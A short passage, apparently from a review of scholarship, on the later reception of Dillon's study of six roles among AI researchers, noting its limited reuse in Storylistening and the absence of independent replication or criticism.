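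Dillon herself has made the only clear later use of the six roles. She and Craig list them in *Storylistening* to illustrate what AI researchers have in common as a group, but do not apply them to new evidence. Ady and Rice do not cite the study, although their interview study is similar in size and subject.

No independent researchers appear to have used the six roles, tried to replicate the study or criticized it at length, though citations in books and in languages other than English may have been missed. The lack of criticism does not show that other researchers accept the findings, because nobody appears to have tested them.
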